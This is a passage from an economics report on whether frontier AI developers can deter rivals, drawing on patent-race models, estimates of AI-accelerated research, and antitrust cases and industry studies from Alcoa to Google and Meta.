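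If there are two possible routes into the market, the incumbent would have to beat an offer of 1,111 on each. That would cost 2,222, far more than it gains by remaining the only firm. The same problem arises if there is a second entrant with its own technology. Even if both entrants would otherwise enter and reduce the incumbent's profit to 625, stopping them would gain it only 1,875, less than the 2,222 it would have to spend.

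Frontier AI resembles these less favourable cases more than the original one. It has several leaders and many technical routes, and a developer can rarely use patents to stop others from reproducing a capability. A leader may still spend heavily on research, but mostly to win customers from the other leaders or keep its own. If that spending also discourages entrants, the effect is largely a by-product.

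### When success is uncertain

Unlike the highest bidder in an auction, the firm that spends the most on research can still lose. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1982) models a race in which spending only raises a firm's chance of success. In this model, the incumbent spends less than the challenger on drastic innovations. Gilbert attributes this to the replacement effect, in which the incumbent keeps earning its old profits until some firm succeeds and so has less reason to hurry.

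The drastic innovation from the earlier example, which cuts costs from 60 to zero, shows the reversal. Suppose each firm can run one research project that costs 900 and has an even chance of success. If both succeed, a coin toss decides which gets the patent. The project is worth 1,250 to the entrant if the incumbent does no research and about 938 if it does. Both figures exceed the cost, so the entrant goes ahead either way. The project is then worth only about 838 to the incumbent, so only the entrant does the research.

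Pre-emption can return when the new technology is a close substitute for the old one. Gilbert reports that, with plausible numbers, the incumbent can invest at more than twice the entrant's rate. In the example with profits of 2,500 and 1,111, suppose that the firms race until one succeeds and that profits then last forever. If they start from equal spending and the interest rate is 5%, the incumbent gains more than the entrant from a little extra research only if each firm could expect to succeed within five years on average. Short product lives weaken the case for pre-emptive research. If newer technology wiped out everyone's profits after about a year on average, which is closer to the pace of AI, the limit would fall from five years to less than three months.

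Reinganum extended the model in 1985 to a series of drastic innovations, each of which makes its inventor the next incumbent. The incumbent spends less than any single challenger, so leadership tends to change hands. With four challengers, the incumbent would have less than a one-in-five chance of making the next discovery. The lead in AI rankings has also changed hands often, but the leaders haven't obviously reduced their efforts. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, count seven updates to OpenAI's GPT-4 in less than 20 months, several of them shortly after a competitor had taken first place. OpenAI may have held improvements back until it needed them, or it may have released models so often that some were bound to come soon after a rival's.

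### Small leads and leapfrogging

Past research gives a firm no advantage in an auction or in Reinganum's race. When it does give an advantage, a tiny head start can decide the outcome. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues worked out the conditions for this in their 1983 paper *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*. In their simplest model, research would be profitable for one firm but not for two, each firm's chance of discovery grows with the time it has spent on research, and neither firm can speed up its research.

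The leader is the first to gain enough experience that staying in the race is profitable even against a competitor. After that it will not quit, so the follower would lose money by continuing. The follower can foresee this, so it drops out at the start, even if it is almost as likely as the leader to make the discovery, because it can never become the more likely winner.

A follower that can leapfrog, or jump ahead, has a reason to stay. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen:

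- Research may have stages. If the leader has a 30% chance of completing the first stage in any month and the follower has a 20% chance, the follower will complete it alone and first about a third of the time. The former leader may then be the one to give up.
- Firms may see each other's efforts only after a delay, so that a follower can catch up before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks to nothing, a small lead becomes decisive again.

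A new training method can put a trailing AI developer in the lead, and developers usually learn of a rival's training run when the model comes out, or through leaks. The market also supports more than one developer, so a follower can earn something without finishing first. A lead of a few weeks is therefore unlikely to make everyone else give up.

If a leader did discourage its followers, it would not have to outspend anyone afterwards. Gilbert compares such a leader to the leading boat in a sailing race, which can stay in front by blocking the wind without putting up more sail. A leader may therefore spend little on research after deterring its rivals, or spend heavily in a race it could easily lose.

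Ulrich Doraszelski's 2003 simulations, which Gilbert also surveys, give another reason for followers to outspend leaders: a firm with a large stock of knowledge can rely on it, while a firm with less has to work harder. The follower always spends more if extra experience brings diminishing returns. If it brings increasing returns, the leader has a reason to keep building its stock, although a follower may still try to catch up once it has learned enough. *Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites three studies of other industries, published between 1995 and 2004, in which firms that had fallen behind tried harder to innovate. Whether the same holds in AI depends heavily on whether a better model makes the next one easier to build.

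### How much AI speeds up AI research

There is now good reason to think that a leader in AI research outspends its challengers. Developers use the models they sell to write code and help run experiments. Estimates of the effect vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) compared several estimates in August. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) drew on a new investigation of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

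| Estimated speed-up | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 to 1.2 times | Coding | A METR study, probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part |
| 4 times | Coding | The geometric mean in an Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 |
| 2 times | Coding | Daniel Kokotajlo's judgement after weighing the other evidence |
| 1.7 times | All the labour in AI research | A private estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
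| About 1.7 times | Anthropic's overall rate of progress | METR's estimate that progress has doubled and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration |

Coding four times as fast doesn't make research four times as fast, since experiments still need computing time and somebody has to choose them. Staff may also overestimate how much their tools help. METR's figure is the most relevant to a lead because it covers overall progress, and the investigators had deep access to the company. The figure is still rough, and METR would not be surprised if the total acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

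Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, reads the resulting report as evidence that Anthropic has already met the threshold.

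How much this lengthens a lead depends on whether followers speed up too. Suppose a follower starts three months behind and the leader then works at twice the old pace for a year. If the follower continues at the old pace, it will end the year 7.5 months behind. If it works at 1.7 times the old pace, it will be only 3.3 months behind. Followers can get some of the benefit by paying for the leader's models or downloading open ones, but if the leader uses a new model internally before releasing it, only the leader benefits from that model until then.

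The public record doesn't yet show the leaders widening their lead. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was less far behind at its release in autumn 2026 than DeepSeek-R1 was in January 2025. Lifland and colleagues put the Chinese developers about four months behind in August on one capability index, but suspected that the true gap was larger, because a four-month lag would have meant that a Chinese model already matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which they thought was false. These comparisons leave out unreleased models, where a lead from AI-assisted research would probably appear first.

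### What else favours each side

A leader may benefit from having more users, because they generate more data for improving its model. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, think this advantage has faded. Until late 2024, developers made progress mainly by training on more human-produced data. They now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks in virtual environments and learns from the attempts that succeed. A developer can build those environments without having many users. Developers still learn from usage where their models fail and which tasks people will pay for, so the advantage has probably shrunk without disappearing.

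Intense price competition may also help a leader. Gilbert cites work by Jan Boone in which the firm that values a cheaper production method most is the most efficient one when competition is aggressive and the least efficient one when competition is weak. Falling prices suggest that competition among AI developers is aggressive.

Followers benefit from what leaders have already learned. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Google had more money and computing capacity than any start-up, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. The replacement effect is one possible reason, because Google had a profitable search business to protect. Korinek and Vipra offer a simpler one, that the rise of language models surprised Google's researchers. People also take knowledge with them when they leave a company. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic,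 and Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI.

Waiting also lowers the cost of reaching a given level of capability. Goldstein and Salib cite an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training to a fixed level halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $770 million in three months and $350 million in a year. Close followers therefore need other ways to save money, such as distillation or aiming slightly below the frontier. Aiming lower saves money because each further gain in performance requires a much larger increase in computing. These diminishing returns resemble those in Doraszelski's simulations, but AI that speeds up research pushes towards increasing returns.

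### Three views from 2024

In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj predicted a highly concentrated market. They expected incumbents to keep innovators out by controlling complementary assets, the other things a firm needs to profit from a good model. They listed six: computing, the ability to serve models, safety and governance procedures, benchmarks, non-public data, and the data that users generate. They did not expect patents or secrecy to protect incumbents for long. They expected newcomers to mostly build applications on the incumbents' models.

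The prediction of concentration was right, at least for sales to businesses. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together took 95% of spending on model APIs in 2026, up from 88% a year earlier. The explanation based on complementary assets holds up less well. Google owned far more of these assets than Anthropic did, yet Google lost share while Anthropic gained. Anthropic could rent much of what it lacked, though doing so costs most of its revenue. Moonshot and DeepSeek also build competitive models of their own, so the leaders have not confined everyone else to applications.

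Azoulay and colleagues also thought a "rogue" technology giant, perhaps Meta, might keep powerful models open for its own strategic reasons. Open models have stayed close to the frontier, but the strongest ones in December 2026 came from Moonshot and, among American companies, Amazon.

When Korinek and Vipra first described the market, in September 2023, OpenAI was well ahead. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, and users preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only 57.7% of the time. Korinek and Vipra still warned that economies of scale could concentrate the market later, and that this could also concentrate political power. Sales have since become more concentrated, but not around OpenAI, which led in users and revenue at the time. Anthropic, which made the fourth-ranked model, now has the largest share of business spending. xAI had reached the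 top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone with enough money could enter. Two years later, as part of SpaceX, it still had far fewer business customers in Ramp's data than Anthropic or OpenAI.

In *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Joshua Gans put more weight on data, arguing that lasting market power would depend on whether firms could trade it with one another. Little since then suggests that data alone decides who leads, and Google's falling share is evidence against it. Goldstein and Salib point out that Gans's analysis, like the other early ones, came before reasoning models and before DeepSeek showed how quickly a low-cost follower could catch up.

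Goldstein and Salib's own view, that low-cost followers will keep turning new capabilities into commodities, also has mixed support. Prices have fallen quickly, and Anthropic spent more than it earned in the first nine months of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with monopoly profits. But open models still receive very little of what businesses spend on AI. Goldstein and Salib also argue that fixed costs are small relative to the market, comparing a $1 billion training run with OpenAI's expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. But a single training run is only part of the cost of staying at the frontier, and Menlo Ventures' figures suggest that total development costs are large relative to business spending on AI.

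## What do antitrust cases and industry studies show?

The economic models show that keeping a rival out can be profitable, but not how often firms do it. That is hard to observe, because a company that decides against entering a market rarely announces it. Antitrust cases help because courts can make firms hand over internal documents, which sometimes reveal what managers feared. Industry studies usually have to infer motives from behaviour, but they can compare incumbents that face a likely entrant with similar incumbents that don't.

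### Alcoa and capacity built ahead of demand

The best-known American case about capacity concerns the Aluminum Company of America, or Alcoa. Patents protected its smelting process until 1909, and it was still the only American producer of new aluminium ingot when the federal government sued it in 1937. Alcoa replied that it had excluded nobody and had only expanded as demand grew. In 1945 a federal appeals court ruled against Alcoa, which supplied more than 90% of the new ingot sold in the United States, with imports making up the rest. Judge Learned Hand wrote that nothing had compelled the company to "keep doubling and redoubling its capacity before others entered the field".

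Hand dealt more with the effect of this expansion than with whether Alcoa feared rivals. He mentioned one or two failed attempts to enter the industry but did not think the government had to prove a specific plan to exclude anyone. The case can't settle Alcoa's motive. A company that expected demand to grow and never thought about rivals would have built many of the same plants, and Dixit's model shows that a lack of idle plants would not rule out deterrence.

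Rivals entered the aluminum industry after the government financed new smelters during the Second World War and sold most of them to Reynolds and Kaiser afterwards. By 1950 Alcoa had only about half of American capacity, and a judge declined to break it up. The cost of a smelter may therefore have kept rivals out at least as much as Alcoa's expansion did.

American law has since become more relaxed about early expansion. In 1980 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) dismissed a complaint against DuPont, which made a white pigment more cheaply than its rivals and was building enough capacity to take most of the growth in demand. The commissioners thought the expansion made sense given DuPont's lower costs. In 2004 the Supreme Court confirmed that having a monopoly is lawful unless it is accompanied by anticompetitive conduct. No court has overruled the Alcoa decision, but it would probably pose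 little legal risk to a developer that signed contracts for data centres early.

### Microsoft, Netscape and Java

The evidence of fear is much clearer in *United States v. Microsoft*. In the mid-1990s, more than 90% of Intel-compatible personal computers ran Microsoft's Windows. Software companies wrote for Windows first because it had the most users, and the resulting range of software attracted more users, so a new operating system would have had few programs to run.

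Netscape's browser, Navigator, and Sun Microsystems' programming language, Java, threatened this arrangement, although neither was an operating system. Developers could write programs that relied on Navigator or Java instead of Windows, and those programs would run on many kinds of computer. If enough developers did so, buyers would no longer need Windows. Bill Gates described this danger in a memo to his executives in May 1995, about five months after Navigator went on sale.

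Microsoft responded mainly by restricting its rivals' distribution. Its licences barred computer makers from removing its browser, Internet Explorer, or displaying Navigator more prominently. It offered internet providers such as AOL a place on the Windows desktop if they promoted Internet Explorer and limited their distribution of Navigator. To counter Java, it gave developers programming tools that produced software that worked properly only on Windows, and misled them about this. It also gave Internet Explorer away, but the appeals court did not hold it liable for that.

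In 2001 the D.C. Circuit unanimously found that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly, but it threw out an order to split the company in two. The government did not have to prove that Navigator or Java would have become a real alternative to Windows. It only had to show that both were plausible threats at the time and that conduct like Microsoft's could help preserve a monopoly. The judges thought a stricter rule would give monopolists "free reign to squash nascent, albeit unproven, competitors at will".

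Navigator's share of browser use fell from about three quarters at the start of 1997 to about half by the summer of 1998, partly because Internet Explorer improved and was free. Nobody knows whether Microsoft delayed competition in operating systems, because Navigator was far from replacing one. The final orders came in 2002 and expired in 2011. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on remedies in the later Google case says the Microsoft orders also covered server and network software. That software was not the focus of the original case, but by 2002 it had become the newest threat to Windows.

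### Google and the default search engine

Google acted in web search much as Microsoft had, but the rival it first acted against was already a direct competitor. At first, Google let Apple offer other search engines alongside its own. In 2005 it began paying Apple to make Google the only preset search engine in the Safari browser, because it worried that Yahoo might replace it. This account comes from the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), which argues one side's case but takes these facts from the trial judge's findings. In 2009 and 2012, Apple asked to be free to choose another default and still be paid for searches that went to Google, but Google refused. Google made similar deals with phone makers, wireless carriers and other browser companies, and by 2021 it was paying $26.3 billion a year under such deals, almost four times all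 its other search costs combined.

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google's contracts to be the default search engine broke Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the federal law against monopolisation. Few people change the search engine that comes with their device, so the contracts covered about half of all US searches. People who had downloaded Google's Chrome browser made another 20%. Search engines use what people type and click to improve their results. One of Google's ranking systems used 13 months of this data, as much as Microsoft's Bing would collect in more than 17 years. Better results brought in more users and more advertising revenue, some of which paid for the next round of contracts. Google's share of US searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89% in 2020.

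The Google search case gives some direct evidence of delayed entry. Judge Mehta found that other firms had largely avoided investing in general search despite its high profit margins. Apple, which Google paid to distribute its search engine, was perhaps the most plausible entrant, since it already had the money and the users. Apple executive Eddy Cue did not dispute that Google's payments had discouraged Apple from building a search engine.

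Google responds that Apple and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, "sensibly chose" the search engine that gave their users the best experience and earned them the most money, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Google users a small sum to make Bing their default on a desktop computer for 14 days. A third of those who accepted kept Bing afterwards, and 64% of that group said it was better than they had expected. So the Google default had kept some people from discovering a decent rival. But most of those who tried Bing went back to Google, and the paper estimates that making Bing the default for everyone would leave users considerably worse off. Google would probably still have led without the contracts, but by a smaller margin.

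### Generative AI in the Google case

Generative AI played almost no part in Judge Amit Mehta's decision that Google had broken the law. The 286-page ruling mentioned ChatGPT twice and OpenAI not at all, according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*. By the 2025 remedies hearing, generative AI was one of the main subjects. Apple's Eddy Cue testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because people were using chatbots. He thought existing search engines could not displace Google at Apple, but companies such as OpenAI and Perplexity had a chance.

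Google had some ways to slow these companies down. Its contracts with three Android partners limited their freedom to install and promote other AI assistants, and it waived those terms only weeks before the hearing. OpenAI had also asked to use Google's search results to make ChatGPT's answers more reliable, and Google declined. Neither fact proves that Google was deterring entry. A company may refuse to supply a competitor simply because it wants to keep a good input for its own product.

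In September 2025 Judge Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts for its search engine, Chrome browser and AI assistants. He also ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. But he did not make Google sell Chrome, and he let it keep paying for default placement, partly because well-funded AI companies might now be able to compete for those placements. He also wrote that a ban on payments might have ruined Mozilla and raised phone prices. The US Department of Justice objects that Google could use its monopoly profits to suppress the competitive threat from AI before the court reconsiders.

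Allcott and colleagues' work raises a doubt about the data sharing as well. They estimated from Bing's search logs that giving Google's data to Microsoft might change market shares only a little.

Google's appeal of the ruling and the government's cross-appeal for a payment ban are both pending. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, but as of October 21 the court had not set a date. The remedies took effect in February 2026. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported in May that no data sharing had started because a technical committee had not yet worked out the terms. It is too early to know whether the order will help any rival enter the market.

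### Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp

In *FTC v. Meta*, Facebook, now called Meta, had bought possible rivals. It paid $1 billion in 2012 for the photo-sharing app Instagram, which had 13 employees. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had written to his finance chief that "what we're really buying is time", because Facebook could copy the best features of an app like Instagram before another one grew as large. In 2014 Facebook paid about $19 billion for WhatsApp. The FTC argued that Facebook feared WhatsApp would add a social network to its messaging service.

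The FTC's loss in November 2025 had little to do with Facebook's motives. Judge James Boasberg required the agency to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the ruling, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that Meta's position in 2012 and 2014 made no difference to that question. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends, mainly Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) found that this market no longer made sense. Only 17% of Americans' time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, went to content from friends. Most of what they watched was video from strangers, much as on TikTok and YouTube. Once the judge counted those two apps, Meta's share was too low for a monopoly.

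Boasberg never decided whether the purchases had removed real competitors. The FTC had reviewed both and chosen not to challenge them, as Wilson Sonsini's *Federal Court Doesn’t “Like” FTC Claim That Meta Is a Monopolist* points out. The purchases didn't close the market permanently, since TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly American users by early 2025. But an independent Instagram could have competed with Facebook for six years before TikTok came. The FTC has appealed, and was still trying to revive the case in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

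### Why so few cases are about low prices

None of these cases was mainly about low prices, even though the theory began with limit pricing. This is in large part because of the test the Supreme Court set in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993).

In 1980 Liggett, a small cigarette manufacturer that later became Brooke Group, started selling unbranded cigarettes for about 30% less than the famous brands. Brown & Williamson was losing customers to them, so in 1984 it introduced its own unbranded cigarettes at a lower price than Liggett's. Liggett sued, arguing that its larger rival was selling at a loss to force Liggett to raise its prices. A jury agreed, and Liggett stood to receive nearly $150 million. The trial judge set the verdict aside, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision.

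A plaintiff who complains of predatory pricing must prove two things:

- The defendant charged less than an appropriate measure of its own costs.
- It had a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses later, through higher prices. In a monopolisation case, the plaintiff must show a "dangerous probability" of this.

Liggett had enough evidence that Brown & Williamson had priced below cost, but not that it could recoup its losses. Brown & Williamson had only about 12% of the cigarette market, so it could have recouped them only if the other manufacturers had gone along with higher prices. The Court didn't think the evidence showed that they would.

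The first requirement makes ordinary limit pricing lawful, because an incumbent can keep an entrant out without charging less than its costs, as in the earlier worked example. The justices knew that some prices that cover costs might still harm competition, but doubted that courts could identify them without also discouraging price cuts that help customers.

Even proving a loss is hard. Many courts compare the price with average variable cost, which counts only costs that rise with output. Suppose an answer from an AI model costs $4 in chips and electricity, and its share of the training cost is another $6. A developer that charged $5 would lose $5 on each answer, but its price would still be above its average variable cost.

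A case against American Airlines shows how hard it is to prove predatory pricing. The government alleged that American added flights from Dallas–Fort Worth until small low-cost airlines gave up, then cut flights and raised fares. In 2003 an appeals court rejected all four of the government's ways of measuring cost, and the case ended without a trial. Plaintiffs occasionally get further, as in 2005, when another appeals court let Spirit Airlines take a similar claim against Northwest to trial. The shortage of successful cases is weak evidence about how often incumbents cut prices to deter entrants, since most such cuts would be legal.

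### Which rivals did the incumbents act against?

Microsoft acted forcefully against products that were not yet competitors but could become substitutes. The other cases fit that pattern less well.

| Incumbent | Who threatened it | Did they already compete directly? | Main response | Later entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa | Other possible aluminium producers | No | Built capacity early | Followed government spending on smelters |
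| Microsoft | Netscape and Java | No | Restricted distribution | Effect on operating systems unknown |
| Google | Yahoo, then other search engines | Yes | Paid for exclusive defaults | No serious search rival for over a decade, then chatbots |
| Facebook | Instagram and WhatsApp | Partly | Bought them | TikTok, with a different kind of product |

An incumbent has good reasons to act early. A young product is cheap to buy and easy to hold back, and a substitute for the incumbent's main business threatens much more of its profit than another small competitor does. But the incumbent first has to recognise the threat. Gates recognised the threat from Netscape within months. Google built strong defences against other search engines, but the most serious challenge to those defences came from chatbots, and Facebook's purchases did not protect it from TikTok.

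The legal record may also exaggerate the pattern, because an incumbent that ignored a small rival would never have been sued for it. In addition, the Microsoft decision has given enforcers a reason since 2001 to present cases as being about nascent threats, and an email that calls a small company dangerous is good evidence for such a case.

Microsoft, Google and Facebook each used an advantage they already had. Microsoft controlled the Windows desktop, Google could pay distributors more than its rivals could, and Facebook had the money to buy growing companies. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to Netscape would be a product that came between its model and its customers, such as a coding assistant that could switch between several companies' models. The assistant's maker might never train a frontier model, but the assistant could make the models interchangeable and push their prices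 down.

### Studies of capacity

In *Excess Capacity as a Barrier to Entry* (1987), Marvin Lieberman looked for Alcoa's alleged strategy among the makers of 38 chemical products. If incumbents were building plants to keep others out, they should have expanded earlier than newcomers would have, before demand caught up with existing capacity. He found that they rarely did. Incumbents and newcomers invested in similar circumstances, and most of the spare capacity had ordinary causes, such as fluctuating demand and the need to build chemical plants on a large scale. In a companion paper, he found that incumbents in concentrated industries did build faster after a newcomer had entered, which may have kept the newcomer small.

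J. Anthony Cookson's *Anticipated Entry and Entry Deterrence* (2018) found more evidence of deterrence among American casinos. Companies announce new casinos well before they open, so Cookson could identify which incumbents faced a planned competitor. Those incumbents tended to enlarge their own casinos, and the more they expanded, the more likely the newcomer was to abandon its plan. Growth in the local market would not easily explain both findings, because it should encourage newcomers as well as incumbents to build.

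Robert Seamans's *Fighting City Hall* (2012) examines data on more than 3,000 American cable television systems. In towns where the local government could have set up its own cable service, incumbents upgraded their networks sooner than incumbents elsewhere, but took longer to offer the new services that the upgrades made possible. This pattern is unusually good behavioural evidence that they upgraded partly to deter entry, because firms that upgraded only to sell the new services would have had no reason to wait.

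These studies suggest that incumbents build to deter entry when they expect a particular rival. There is less evidence that they follow the broader strategy Hand described, of staying ahead of every possible newcomer.

### Studies of prices and advertising

The best-known study of prices is *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (2008), by Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson. They studied the growth of Southwest, a low-cost airline, between 1993 and 2004. Southwest often served two airports before it began to fly between them. Once it served both, it was far more likely to start flying that route, so the airlines already on the route could see the threat. Goolsbee and Syverson compared those airlines' fares before and after Southwest began serving both airports.

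The incumbents cut fares substantially, and more than half of Southwest's total effect on fares came before it began flying the route. Fares did not fall in the same way on routes from other airports in the same city that had no Southwest flights, so lower demand or cheaper fuel is an unlikely explanation. The largest cuts were on routes that initially had few competitors.

The motive is harder to establish. An airline might cut fares to keep Southwest away, or because it expected Southwest to come and wanted to build loyalty among its own passengers first. Goolsbee and Syverson found mixed evidence. *A Model of Dynamic Limit Pricing with an Application to the Airline Industry* (2020), by Andrew Sweeting, James Roberts and Chris Gedge, extends the 1982 Milgrom and Roberts model, in which an incumbent sets a low price to signal low costs. In the extended model, the incumbent has to keep signaling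 for as long as the threat of entry lasts. This model could produce fare cuts as large as the real ones. The real cuts were deepest on routes where Southwest's entry was neither very likely nor very unlikely, which fits deterrence better than an attempt to build loyalty.

Incumbent airlines offered customers better deals when Southwest threatened to enter their routes, but Jeffrey Prince and Daniel Simon found in 2015 that the incumbents' flights also ran late more often. The airlines may have been cutting costs to prepare for a price war.

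Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison designed a test for entry deterrence that doesn't require a sudden threat, in *Strategic Entry Deterrence and the Behavior of Pharmaceutical Incumbents Prior to Patent Expiration* (2011). It uses Bain's distinction between blockaded, deterred and accommodated entry. Few generic makers will enter when a drug with small sales loses its patent, while a drug with very large sales will attract them whatever the incumbent does. The incumbent can change the outcome only in markets between these extremes. If it isn't trying to deter entry, its behaviour should change steadily with market size, so unusual behaviour in mid-sized markets is a sign of deterrence.

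The Ellisons applied the test to 63 drugs that lost their patents between 1986 and 1992. Advertising a drug to doctors also helps the makers of generic copies, since pharmacists can often supply the copy instead. Advertising is therefore a "soft" investment in Fudenberg and Tirole's sense, and an incumbent that wants to deter entry should advertise less. Incumbents in medium-sized markets advertised less, and they were more likely to cut advertising shortly before the patent expired. The evidence on other strategies was less consistent. With so few drugs, a handful of unusual ones could also have a large effect on the results.

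Survey evidence suggests that such indirect methods are common. In a survey of nearly 300 product managers that Robert Smiley published in 1988, many more reported discouraging entrants by advertising or by hiding a product's profits than by keeping prices low or holding spare capacity. Managers may have underreported low prices and spare capacity because these sounded more incriminating. But hiding profits costs a firm little, and neither a court nor a study of prices would easily detect it.

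### Weighing the two kinds of evidence

The cases are a poor guide to how common deterrence is, because enforcers choose cases that look suspicious. They show what a few very large incumbents feared and did. They are weaker evidence of effects, because we can't observe what would have happened if, for example, Google had not paid Apple. A court's verdict doesn't settle the economic question either. Meta won because its market had changed, which leaves open whether it gained by buying Instagram. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three failed attempts by US enforcers to break up large technology companies, but in the search case Google kept Chrome despite losing on liability.

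The studies have a different bias. They need many similar markets and a threat of entry that researchers can date, so they cover airline routes and casinos better than industries with a single national or global market. Journals may also prefer to publish studies that find an effect. Researchers mostly measure prices and capacity, whereas the technology companies relied on contracts and acquisitions.

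Even so, both kinds of evidence show that incumbents react to entrants that have not yet arrived, and react more when the threat is specific and they already have few competitors. There is much less evidence that they keep rivals out for long. The best examples here are the casinos in Cookson's study and Google's contracts, though a different technology eventually offered a way around the contracts.

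### What AI has in common with these markets

Frontier AI resembles each of these industries in some respects, and none of them in all.

| Industry | What frontier AI shares with it | An important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium and chemicals | Firms must order large, expensive capacity ahead of demand | Developers can rent out spare chips or use them for research |
| Operating systems | A product built on top can weaken the incumbent's hold on customers | Businesses can usually change models more easily than they could leave Windows |
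| Web search | Defaults bring in users, and usage shows where the product fails | AI has several strong competitors |
| Social media | An entrant can arrive with a new kind of product | People don't need to use the same model as their friends |
| Airlines | Prices are public, and rivals can see many entrants coming | A new model takes months to train, while an airline can move an aircraft quickly |
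| Drugs | Development is expensive and imitation is cheap | No patent sets the date when imitators arrive |

Consumer chatbots most resemble web search. Phone makers and browser companies can put one assistant in front of millions of people. Google already has contracts with many of these companies, and it has signed agreements with Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo to promote its Gemini app. But control of distribution did not determine which chatbot led early on. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in the Google case, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion queries a day in March 2025 and Gemini had about 140 million. OpenAI had neither a phone operating system nor a major browser, so a good enough new product could evidently reach users without being the default on their devices.

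Sales to businesses are harder to compare with any of these industries. A company that buys through an API chooses its model deliberately, so defaults matter less, and it can test a competitor's model at little cost. Some of the conditions under which airlines cut fares are present, because developers can often see who is about to release a model. But the largest fare cuts came on routes with few competitors, and an AI developer already has to match the prices of other leaders. It would have more to gain from something those leaders could not easily copy, such as a long-term claim on scarce chips or an exclusive agreement with a large distributor.

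## Can a leader tie up chips, money, people and customers?

Microsoft and Google held rivals back mainly by limiting their access to customers. An incumbent can also limit rivals' access to inputs, by buying up something they need or persuading suppliers not to sell to them. Economists call both practices foreclosure, whether the incumbent cuts off access or only worsens it. Foreclosure can be profitable even if the rival keeps some access.

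### Raising rivals' costs

An incumbent can gain by raising its competitors' production costs instead of lowering its own. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why this may work better than predatory pricing. A firm using predatory pricing has to take losses first, usually larger ones than its smaller victim's. But a competitor whose costs have risen cuts its output quickly, so the price goes up and the incumbent profits even if the competitor survives.

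Suppose a leader and a rival choose their outputs at the same time, with the earlier demand curve (the price is 100 minus total output). Each has a cost of 20 per unit, much of it for chips. Each earns about 711, and customers pay about 47 per unit. The leader then buys a stock of chips it doesn't need, which drives up their market price. This raises the rival's cost to 40 per unit but the leader's only to 25, because the leader gets most of its chips under older contracts. The leader now earns 900, the rival earns 225, and customers pay 55. The leader gains overall if the unneeded chips cost it less than about 189. The purchase would also keep out a newcomer that had to spend 400 to enter.

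In this example, the leader gains only if the rival's cost rises more than twice as much as its own. Salop and Scheffman's general condition is that the price at which the incumbent can sell its original output must rise by more than its average cost does. The incumbent therefore has to be less exposed than its rivals to the input's higher price, for instance because it has older contracts, makes the input itself, or uses less of it. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) applied the theory to "overbuying" inputs and to incumbents that own their suppliers.

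Others doubt that these conditions are common. In an FTC working paper, Coate and Kleit compared the theory with two well-known cases and found that it fitted the facts of neither. They accepted its logic but called its practical uses "extremely limited".

### Contracts that tax entry

In 1987 Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed how an incumbent and its customer can use a contract to take money from an entrant that hasn't arrived yet. Suppose a customer values a product at 100 and the incumbent can supply it for 50. An entrant may appear later, with a cost equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Without a contract, an entrant with a cost below 50 enters and charges just under 50. Otherwise the customer pays the incumbent 100. The customer and the incumbent each gain 25 on average.

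Now suppose the incumbent offers a price of 75, with a fee of 50 if the customer leaves. The customer will switch only if the entrant charges 25 or less, so an entrant with a cost of 40 stays out even though it is more efficient than the incumbent. The customer gains 25 either way. The incumbent gains 25 if the customer stays and 50 if the customer leaves, which averages 31.25. Entry is half as likely as before, and the incumbent's extra profit comes from the entrants that still enter.

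The fee keeps efficient entrants out because it is twice what the incumbent loses when the customer leaves. A fee of 25 would cover that loss, and every entrant with a cost below 50 could still win the customer.

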